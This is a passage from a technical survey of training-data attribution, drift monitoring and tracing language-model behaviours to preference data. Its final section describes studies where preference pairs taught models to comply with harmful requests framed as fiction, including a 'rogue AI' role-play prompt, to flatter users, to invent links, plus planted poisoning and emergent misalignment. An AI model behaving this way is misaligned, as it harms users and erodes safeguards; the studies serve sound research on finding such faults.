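| $x=90$ (faulty) | 0.994 | +0.0107 | +1.88 |

Ranking the rows by the size of their estimated influence puts a correct row first. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own regression example, and warn that influence estimates can be misleading about extreme points even when the estimates correlate well with the true effects overall.

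As the section on outliers showed, repairing the model alone moves the attribution at $x=8$ from −0.70 to −12. The influence estimate of that change is only −0.06, but the actual change is −11.3. Removing the row from the background as well lowers the mean to 4.5 and raises the attribution to $2\times(8-4.5)=+7$.

### Correcting for leverage

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same correction more widely. They multiply each example's influence by $1/(1-h_i)$, where for logistic regression

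$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss, not the average loss. The correction reuses the inverse Hessian from the influence function, so it adds almost no computation.

Rescaling the estimates is also useful when the data has no typing errors. In ordinary regression the leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, so when a model has nearly as many parameters as training rows, most rows have high leverage. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets has 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from this and other datasets, refitted the models and compared the actual changes with the estimates. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, and the plain ones were usually too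 small. The two agreed when there were far more rows than features, or when a strong penalty kept the coefficients small.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the correction on mislabelled examples. They took a test picture of, say, a car, added it to the training data labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that picture. Plain influence again tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled version came much closer.

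### Duplicated errors

Even exact retraining can miss an error that occurs more than once. Suppose the faulty ninth row appears twice in the table. Removing one copy changes the slope by only 0.005, because the other copy holds the line in place. Removing both changes it by 1.89, about 350 times as much. Tested one at a time, each copy would matter less than the correct row at $x=1$, whose removal changes the slope by 0.013. Hu and colleagues give the general formula: removing all $c$ copies of a row with leverage $h$ has

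$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one.

One remedy is to remove the top-ranked row, recalculate all the scores and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this works better than taking the top rows from a single ranking, including on real data and with neural networks. In the duplicated example, though, the first step would remove the correct row at $x=8$, because removing that row raises the slope most. Merging identical or nearly identical rows and scoring each group as a unit would find the error immediately.

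### Systematic label errors and Psi

Many data faults affect a whole group of rows. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a developer whose script labelled all five cars in the training data as animals. The model then classifies a new car as an animal, and correcting any one of the five labels does not change that prediction.

They compare this to an election that one side wins by 56 votes to 45. No single vote decided it, but a vote for the winner would have been decisive if the other hundred people had split evenly. Their tool, Psi, applies the same reasoning to labels. It generates many alternative versions of the training labels, most of them close to the real ones, and keeps those in which the model classifies the test case correctly and row $i$'s label differs from the recorded one. It then restores the recorded label. The share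 of these versions in which the error returns is the row's *probability of sufficiency*. To avoid retraining for every version, Psi uses a simplified model of the learning algorithm based on values saved from one real training run.

Chakarov and colleagues added errors to 10% of the labels in four datasets and ran Psi on the new mistakes that resulted. The table shows what share of the rows Psi returned had wrong labels. Picking rows at random would score about 10%.

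| Dataset | Errors added | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews with a certain word marked negative | 58% | 100% |
| Incomes | One demographic group marked high-income | 70% | 100% |
| Two well-separated groups (synthetic) | Random | 93% | 38% |
| Two concentric groups (synthetic) | Random | 11% | 18% |

Psi did well on systematic errors in real data. It probably did better with trees because only training rows that share a leaf with the test case can affect that case's prediction, which leaves far fewer rows to check. It did little better than chance on the concentric groups, where logistic regression was already wrong 47% of the time and the added errors caused few new mistakes for Psi to trace.

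Tracing several wrong predictions together also helped. For the film reviews, adding 18 more misclassified cases raised the share of truly mislabelled rows from 45% to 54%, so an investigator with a cluster of similar odd results should trace them together.

### Partitions and neighbourhoods

*PALM* (Krishnan and Wu, 2017) divides the training data into parts that the model treats differently. It starts with several new models, which can be of the same type as the original. It assigns each training row mostly to the new model that best reproduces the original model's prediction, updates the new models, and repeats both steps. A decision tree then learns to predict the assignments from features that people can read. To investigate a wrong prediction, the analyst follows the tree to one part of the training data and inspects the rows there.

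In a classifier that told horror films from comedies by their descriptions, 70% of the mistakes fell into one of ten parts. That figure means little without the size of the part, since a part with 70% of the films would contain about 70% of the mistakes anyway. In a more informative experiment, Krishnan and Wu flipped a quarter of the labels outside the selected part and retrained the model. The wrong prediction changed in at most 1% of trials, compared with up to 5% when they selected the rows most similar in their features and about 25% when they selected rows at random. PALM had therefore found most of the rows the prediction depended on.

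PALM is also fast enough for interactive use. A query on the film data took 0.33 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for the quicker of two nearest-neighbour searches. With 16 parts, the new models matched the original on more than 90% of cases. When they do not match it on the case under investigation, the tree may lead the analyst to the wrong rows.

Rasouli and Yu, in *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, instead use attributions as coordinates, as in the earlier section on finding unusual explanations. For a training row the model gets wrong, they compute Shapley values and retrieve the rows with the most similar values. To test whether these neighbours affect the prediction, they flip all of their labels, retrain and record how often the prediction for the original row changes.

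| Dataset and model | Neighbours by attribution | By feature values | By predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, boosted trees | 0.975 | 0.548 | 0.195 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.334 | 0.209 | 0.077 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 0.933 | 0.742 | 0.163 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.898 | 0.819 | 0.223 |

Flipping the labels of neighbours by attribution had the most effect in all nine combinations of dataset and model that Rasouli and Yu tried. But for the German credit data they flipped 200 of about 800 training labels, which is enough to alter many predictions. The experiment identifies a region of the data that affects the prediction, but it doesn't show that any label in that region is wrong. To make the region easier to inspect, the tool picks a small, varied set of rows from it and explains each with an if-then rule.

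### Subsets that people can describe

*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* introduced Gopher, a system that looks for groups of training rows responsible for a model's bias and describes each group by a short rule. It starts with single conditions, such as "age 45 or over", and combines them. It discards groups below a minimum size, here 5% of the data, and keeps a combination only if removing its rows reduces the bias more than removing the rows for either of its parts. It then ranks the groups by the estimated reduction in bias divided by their share of the rows.

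On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, a logistic regression model was biased by age. Gopher took 18 seconds to search the training data for groups that contributed to the bias. Its top result was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the rows. Retraining without them reduced the bias by 55.2%.

Influence functions make this kind of search fast enough to be practical. For a neural network trained on a table of US incomes, preparation and search took about 1,856 seconds, while retraining after removing one group took more than 10 seconds. In the same time, the network could have been retrained at most about 185 times, but a search with four conditions can involve more than 10,000 groups. However, the estimates for this network were far too small, even with a second-order influence function that accounts for interactions between the removed rows.

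The ranking can also hide a defect, as it did with the income data. The table records household income for married people, which makes married men look like high earners. Removing all married people eliminated almost all of the bias, but they make up about 47% of the data, and the ranking divides each group's bias reduction by its size, which kept them out of the top results. Gopher listed narrower groups instead, the best of which reduced the bias by 12%. An investigator should look at the largest total reductions as well as the ranked list.

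Gopher can also find planted rows that look normal. In one experiment, an attacker's rows resembled the real data so closely that a standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers clustered the training rows and ranked the clusters by influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted rows.

### Following the training run

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large neural networks rarely reach. Trajectory-based attribution drops this assumption and follows an example's effect through the recorded training steps.

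With plain gradient descent, leaving $z$ out of step $t$ shifts the next parameters by the learning rate $\eta_t$ times $\nabla L(z)$. Each later step $s$ multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_sH_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian at that step. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, for example, a shift of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 after one step. The estimated effect on a quantity $q$ at the end of training is

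$$\eta_t\,\nabla q^\top\Bigl[\prod_{s>t}(I-\eta_sH_s)\Bigr]\nabla L(z).$$

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the errors in such estimates into three kinds. The formula may not match how the model was trained, the first-order approximation is inexact, and computer arithmetic adds small random differences. They found the random differences relatively minor.

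The most important mismatch is in the optimiser. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Leaving out an example also changes those averages, which affects later steps in a way the formula ignores. Deng and colleagues derived a version that includes this effect and compared both versions with actual retraining, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect ordering.

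| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser improved the estimates in every setting tested, but they were still unreliable at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left to run, so a faulty example from early in training is harder to trace than one from near the end. The comparison also covers only leaving an example out of a single step. If training uses the same example in many passes through the data, leaving it out of all of them could change the model more.

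Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Many attribution tools go through the whole training set again after training to recompute each example's gradient. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead saves compressed gradients during training. When fine-tuning a language model with a billion parameters, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of another tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two tools were equally accurate on a model small enough to retrain repeatedly.

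Nautiyal also tested whether such scores find mislabelled examples and examples planted by an attacker. The scores did no better than two simpler rankings, one by the size of each example's gradient and one by how similar the model's internal representations of the examples were. An analyst who only wants a list of probable label errors may therefore not need training data attribution, which is more useful for explaining a particular result.

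### Influential examples that are not faulty

A training example with a high influence score matters to the result, but it may be a typical example. Mucsányi and colleagues expect the most influential training images for a test image to look like it. An analyst who inspects the top ten and finds only good pictures of the right kind of object has learned little about the fault.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) make the opposite complaint, that the examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled. Both complaints can be true, because an example's score depends on how closely it resembles the test case and on how strongly it affects the model in general. A badly fitted example has a large gradient, so it can rank high for many unrelated predictions. To find examples that make sense as explanations, Barshan and colleagues measure an example's influence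 on one prediction relative to its effect on the whole model. Their method returns more intuitive examples.

That adjustment can remove the rows an investigator needs for debugging. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) show in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that for a model with a single output, the size of a RelatIF score doesn't depend on the training example's label. This is why RelatIF avoids mislabelled examples and is a poor choice for finding them. Their own score measures how much more uncertain a prediction would become without given examples, and it is also designed not to rate examples higher for having noisy labels. It makes sense to start a search for errors with leverage-corrected influence, and to use the relative scores to find which ordinary examples taught the model a pattern.

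No score can determine whether a row is wrong. In the German credit data, the women in Gopher's top group were mostly labeled as good credit risks, and those labels may be accurate. An edit generated by Gopher would have changed these rows to describe men under 45, which would have reduced the bias by 42% but made the records false. In the asthma case from the previous section, the training examples most responsible for asthma's negative attribution would probably be patients with asthma who survived pneumonia, and the hospitals had recorded them correctly.

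## Attributions that change after deployment

A deployed model usually stays fixed while its data changes, so attributions that looked normal at launch can look odd months later. Drift is a change over time in the data or in how the data relates to the outcome. Comparing new attributions with those from launch can show when drift began and which feature it affects.

Three kinds of change need different repairs. If a data pipeline breaks, the records no longer describe the cases correctly, and the pipeline needs to be fixed. If the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts treating older patients, the model's predictions may still be correct for each of them. If the relation between inputs and outcome changes, for example because a new technique makes an operation quicker, the model is out of date and usually needs retraining.

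### Attributing the loss

Attributions of the prediction can't reveal a change that affects only the outcome, for the same reason that they hide wrong labels. Lundberg and colleagues instead explain the model's loss, meaning its error on a case whose true outcome $y$ is known. For squared error, the value of a set of features $S$ becomes

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}}))^2\bigr],$$

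where the features outside $S$ take values from the background data. A negative attribution means that knowing the feature reduced the error. The formula contains $y$, so nobody can compute it until the outcome is known. That takes a few hours for the length of an operation, but twenty years for a model of twenty-year mortality.

Suppose a model predicts 4 hours for heart procedures and 2 hours for all others, and the background data contains no heart procedures. The table shows the attributions to procedure type.

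| Case | Attribution of the prediction | Attribution of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A heart procedure takes 4 hours | +2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| The same procedure, but the type field is blank and the software reads it as "other" | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| A clerk records a 2-hour procedure of another type as a heart procedure | +2 | 4 − 0 = +4 |
| A new technique shortens a heart procedure to 2.5 hours | +2 | 2.25 − 0.25 = +2 |

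A change in the inputs alone doesn't change the first row. If heart procedures increase from 10% to 30% of all procedures, each still gets +2 and −4, but the overall averages change from +0.2 to +0.6 and from −0.4 to −1.2. A positive loss attribution shows that the feature now hurts accuracy, but not whether a clerk or a new technique is responsible, so someone still has to look at the records.

### Three years of simulated deployment

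Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room. They trained it on the first year of data, ran it on the next three years as if it were in use, and plotted each feature's loss attribution over time.

Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss attribution of the room 6 feature changed from negative to positive at the swap. In a real case, the date and feature would narrow the search to procedures labeled with either room from then on. Monitoring the inputs could easily miss such a swap, since swapping the labels of two rooms that are used equally often leaves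 the count for each label the same.

The plots also revealed a fault that data cleaning had missed. The loss attribution of general anaesthesia spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began because the anaesthesia type was blank for a group of procedures at one hospital. The record system normally filled in this field when staff completed a note about putting the patient to sleep. The researchers checked the system and found that a temporary configuration problem had broken the link between the note and the field.

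The third finding was a gradual change in the effect of one feature, which recorded whether a patient was having an atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring tissue around the veins from the lungs. The feature lowered the loss at first, but it became steadily less useful and was harming accuracy by the end. Lundberg and colleagues compared early and late ablations and found a difference far too large to be chance ($p=5.4\times10^{-19}$), even allowing for the 2,185 features they could have picked.

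The ablation records were correct, so the researchers asked the hospital what had changed. It had started using a catheter that freezes the tissue instead of burning it point by point. Newer burning catheters could measure how firmly they touched the heart wall, and specialised technologists had shortened the preparation. These changes made the procedures quicker than the model predicted. The study doesn't separate the effects of the catheters and the staffing, but retraining the model on recent procedures doesn't require separating them.

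Loss attributions can miss a fault that pushes predictions in the right direction. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a mortality model on US health survey data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. They converted the weights from 2011 onwards from kilograms to pounds without adjusting the model. Among people who died, the loss attributions of weight clearly exposed the error. Among survivors they didn't, because the model predicted a lower risk of death at higher weights, so the inflated weights moved its predictions closer to the correct outcome. It therefore makes sense to plot loss attributions separately for each outcome.

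Blood lead, a second feature in the same data, had a real change. Its prediction attributions looked much the same in the old and new data, but its loss attributions were far higher in the new data.

### Explanation shift

When outcomes arrive late or never, an analyst can only monitor inputs, predictions and attributions of the prediction. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to tell old data from new using only the attributions, which were also the coordinates in the explanation embeddings described earlier. They compute attributions for held-out rows from the original data and for the new rows, label the two groups 0 and 1, and train the classifier on part of the combined data. If it does no better than guessing on the remaining rows (an AUC near 0.5), they find no evidence of a shift. If it does clearly better, its coefficients show which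 features' attributions have changed.

An earlier version of *Explanation Shift* (2023) shows that monitoring attributions can detect a change that ordinary input monitoring misses. Two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. The outcome was their product plus a little noise. With 50,000 rows in each sample, a standard test on each feature separately found no significant difference ($p=0.33$ and $0.60$). The same test on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

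The Shapley formula explains the result. If the model has learned $f(x)=x_1x_2$ and the background features are independent, then the expected prediction is 0 until both features are known, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1x_2-0)=\tfrac12x_1x_2,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. The average of $x_1x_2$ equals the correlation, so each feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

This example is a somewhat easy test for attribution monitoring. The average prediction also rises, from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring predictions would detect the change too, as would any input test that looks at both columns together. In a linear model, attribution monitoring can lose its advantage over testing each input column separately. The attribution $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ depends on only one column, so a new correlation between columns leaves the distribution of attributions in each column unchanged.

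Two other synthetic tests support the method better. In one, the researchers shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. Input monitoring raised an alarm, but the attributions didn't change. In the other, the model summed two features. In the new data, the first feature's range moved from 0–1 to 1–2 and the second's from 1–2 to 0–1. These changes cancelled out, so the distribution of predictions stayed the same, but the two features' attributions moved in opposite directions.

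A model trained on 2014 census data from California predicted whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes. Its attributions changed least on 2018 data from California and most on data from Puerto Rico, where the change was mainly due to citizenship status. The census has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico and other US territories, and few Californians have it. The shift may therefore reflect how the census codes birthplace more than how people travel. An analyst could check this by merging that code with the one for people born in the states.

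Mougan and colleagues say their method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, or predict how much accuracy will fall.

### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, argue that attributions can look stable while a model gets worse. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on five datasets, then compared which features had the largest mean absolute SHAP values before and after adding noise to the test data. The noise was either Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, or uniform, which multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifted it up or down.

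| Dataset | Model | Noise | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features that stayed in the top five | Top five positions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random forest | Gaussian | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Synthetic | XGBoost | Gaussian | 0.960 | 0.840 | 4 | 4 |
| Consumer spending | XGBoost | Uniform | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Communities and Crime | XGBoost | Uniform | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 | 1 |
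| German credit | XGBoost | Uniform | 0.720 | 0.679 | 4 | 1 |

The first row is the clearest counter-example because the AUC fell by a tenth while the top five features kept their order. The ranking changed in the last two rows.

Much of the disagreement with Mougan and colleagues arises because they compare full distributions of attributions, while the other study compares feature rankings, which discard most of the information in the attributions. In a linear model with independent features of variance 1, adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 spreads out every feature's attributions by the same factor, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The ranking can't change, but a test on the full distributions would detect the extra spread if its classifier were flexible enough. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which looks for differences in averages, and here the averages stay at zero. The uniform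 noise can reorder features because it rescales them by different amounts.

The kind of drift matters too. Zafar and colleagues describe theirs as a change in the inputs alone. But they kept the labels that belonged to the original values, so the relation between the recorded values and the outcome also changed. In the linear example, the best coefficient for a noisy feature is half the original one:

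$$\beta'=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x+\varepsilon,\,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x+\varepsilon)}=\frac{\beta}{1+1}.$$

When a sensor becomes unreliable, attributions of the model's predictions can show that its readings have become more scattered, but only observed outcomes can show that the readings have become less predictive.

The most worrying result concerns COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. After strong drift in age and race, the random forest's false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% for the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% for the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age wasn't among the top five features before or after the drift, so someone who checked only that list would have had no reason to investigate age. The signed attributions must still have changed, because they add up to the model's score, which rose for the people who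 moved from "low risk" to "high risk".

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors, including a decision tree that they refit to imitate the model on the new data. Their combined system raised an alert in all 22 comparisons, even when the AUC had barely changed. They acknowledge that they haven't properly tested it for false alarms, and a single refitted tree can change a lot from one sample to the next.

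Explanations also stayed stable while performance worsened in data with natural drift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an anomaly detector on card transactions and followed it through four later periods. More than half of the features changed significantly in every period, though tests found no change in their relation to fraud. The top five features' share of importance barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.17, while the detector's F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Explanations from the old detector also described retrained detectors less accurately than newly computed explanations did, so it makes sense to recompute explanations after each update.

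### Assigning a shift to subgroups

When a bank's approval rate rises, an analyst may want to know which applicants caused the rise. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the rise among changes in the make-up of the data. Suppose a decision tree predicts a 10% chance of approval for people without a job, 40% for workers who earn less than $50,000 and 80% for other workers. Between two years, the share of applicants with a job rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of workers who earn less than $50,000 falls from 50% to 40%.

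The average prediction rises from 50% to 58.6%. The change in employment adds 5 points if it comes first and 5.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.2. The change in pay adds 3.2 points if it comes first and 3.6 if it comes second, so its value is 3.4. The two values add up to the full 8.6-point rise. The method uses shares within a subgroup, such as the share of workers with low pay, because changing one of these doesn't require an arbitrary adjustment to the others.

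A single tree can't fully explain a change in the predictions of a model with many trees, because average predictions within the tree's final groups may also change. ShapShift reports the remainder as "unexplained" and picks the tree that makes it smallest. In a random forest for breast cancer, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 points lower for cases after January 1989 than for cases from that month. The unexplained share ranged from 31.2% for the worst of the 100 trees to 0.4% for the best, which attributed most of the fall to a single change in how cell nuclei looked. For neural networks, ShapShift builds a separate tree designed to keep the unexplained share small. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, that share averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

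More than one explanation can leave a small remainder. If employment and age are correlated, for example, one tree may attribute the shift to employment and another to age. Comparing the best few trees would show whether they identify the same applicants.

ShapShift explains changes in predictions, which may be justified, but finding where accuracy fell requires outcomes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup has suffered an unacceptably large loss of performance, then looks for the variables that explain it. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of features whose relation to the outcome has changed, and report that their method needs few examples from the new data. A bank that can't wait for every loan to finish could start with the loans whose outcomes are already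 known, though early defaults may not be typical of the rest.

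## Tracing language model behaviour to training data

In a language model the inputs are text, and one word of a prompt rarely explains a behaviour. If the model flatters a user, the more useful explanation is often inside the network, where a concept such as praise or refusal corresponds roughly to a *direction*, a pattern of activity across many neurons. One way to find a direction is to average the network's activity $h$ over responses that show the behaviour and subtract the average over responses that don't:

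$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns thousands of such directions without labels. Only a few of these *internal features* are active on any one word, and people can often tell what each represents by reading the texts that activate it.

The training data is also too large to read, and most companies don't publish it. Much of the work below therefore uses models from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data and intermediate versions of its models. According to Ai2, the researchers Matlin and Chakraborty chose its Olmo 3 model for a study with influence functions because a document's estimated influence means little unless the model trained on that document.

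### Post-training and preference data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. This often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Developers then train the model on preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

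In theory, preference training turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ limits how far the model can move. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training makes the better one $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as the other. If 0.4 of that difference comes from web links, which the preferred responses happen to contain, then the links alone multiply the odds by $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. The model learns to add links although nobody meant to reward them.

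### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for such unintended lessons before training. They studied Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 built the pairs using heuristic rules and a language model as judge, and took steps to stop the data from favouring long responses. Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Ai2's data.

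The researchers ran every response through the model as it was before DPO and recorded which internal features were active. They sorted the features into 814 groups that tend to be active together, and the pairs into 512 topics. For a feature group $R$, each pair $i$ gets the score

$$u_i=\frac1{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\bigl(\mathbf 1\{c_{ig}>0.01\}-\mathbf 1\{r_{ig}>0.01\}\bigr),$$

where $c_{ig}$ and $r_{ig}$ are the shares of the preferred and rejected responses on which feature $g$ is active. If a refusal group has ten features, of which one appears only in the preferred response, six only in the rejected one and three in both, the score is $(1-6)/10=-0.5$.

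The prediction for a topic is its average score minus the average elsewhere. If refusal averages −0.30 on one topic and +0.05 on the others, the difference of −0.35 means the labels on that topic favour responses that don't refuse. The subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers also sorted pairs into topics without using the preference labels, because otherwise they would have grouped the pairs by the difference they wanted to test.

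They then trained the model and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2=0.9$). A second version of the method, which starts from what the prompts have in common, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Its groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much. Both comparisons used prompts from Dolci, so they don't measure how well the method predicts responses to unfamiliar requests.

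### A rise in harmful compliance

One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. After DPO, the model did comply with more harmful requests, and Bhalla and colleagues found the same in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the largest used a different Ai2 preference dataset). DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may be a general drop in refusals, which is partly a benefit.

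The responsible preference pairs often framed a harmful request as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one whose prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 is more cautious than Goodfire and says such examples account for part of the rise in compliance.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. Filtering removes the suspect pairs. Reward shaping keeps them but subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward, which in the example above would cancel the 2.2 that came from links. Steering adds the concept's direction to the network's activity during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, but it did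 not consistently improve safeguards.

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. But its success is weak evidence about the cause. A developer can increase the multiple until the method adds more refusal than the data removed, so it could succeed even if the suspect pairs did not cause the problem. Filtering is a better test of whether they did.

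Steering the preferred responses towards refusal unexpectedly made the trained model less sensitive to the refusal direction, as if training had compensated for the intervention. Steering the rejected responses worked better.

The researchers also planted a fault by rewriting about 5% of the training examples so that the responses kept mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of standard tests, and all four repairs reduced this. However, the researchers built the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so the test provides more evidence about removing a known fault than about discovering an unknown one.

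### Fan fiction about fish

The second version of the method found several narrow behaviours that few people would think to test for. In one group of preference pairs, the prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred responses described the scene vividly, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories.

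Other groups led the model to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to give links on sensitive topics. The links looked helpful, but almost all were invented. A general test of flattery had shown little change after DPO because flattery increased only on prompts like the physics questions.

These behaviours were harder to remove. The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. For the fan fiction, the researchers deleted the matching preference pairs and retrained, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write the stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage. They suspect that other fan fiction in the preference data strengthened a tendency the model already had.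 Confirming this would require repeating both stages without the earlier examples.

Related concepts can also change together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis, tables and dashes as well. A repair that works may therefore have acted on a broader concept than the analyst intended.

### Ranking training pairs with a probe

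An analyst who has already seen an odd behaviour can instead start from it and search the training data for its cause. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, started from a fault in the older OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model refused some harmful requests on their own but complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

They collected 150 such prompts and recorded the model's response to each before DPO, when it refused, and after, when it complied. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two responses to get a direction, or *probe*, for the new behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely it aligned with the probe. One pair near the top had a prompt requesting a poem that mocked a public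 figure's looks, and its preferred response complied while the rejected one refused.

They then changed the data, repeated DPO and tested the model on 120 real prompts of this type.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None on tests of maths, following instructions and excessive refusal |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
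| Remove the data from the worst 4 of the 20 models that generated it | 84% | No drop in maths |

The first row is the most informative about the cause. At this size, filtering with the probe worked better than filtering with a gradient-based method or a language model judge, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. The probe cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two. But 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, which is far more than a handful of bad examples.

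Xiao and Aranguri infer from the success of swapping that many pairs were mislabelled. The 78% alone doesn't show this, because swapping teaches the model to refuse and would reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. The pairs themselves are better evidence, and their labels seem to have been inconsistent in both directions. The bottom of the ranking included pairs that taught the opposite behaviour, such as one whose preferred response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

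### Persona features and diffuse causes

The probe method builds on earlier work that used directions for persona traits, such as a tendency to flatter, to find training data that encourages those traits. Researchers have applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) notes that Vetter and colleagues (2026) linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate persona features, but established only a correlation. A document can activate a villain feature because it is about villains, even if training on it did not make the model act like one.

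Gradient-based attribution has done better on this point. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a language model scored responses for misalignment and the researchers traced the high-scoring ones to training examples. Removing those examples reduced the misbehaviour about as much as, or more than, removing the ones flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text.

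These methods vary widely in accuracy. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on different parts of a dataset and compared the resulting changes with each method's predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 for a trajectory-based method and 0.26 for EK-FAC, an influence function that needs only the finished model.

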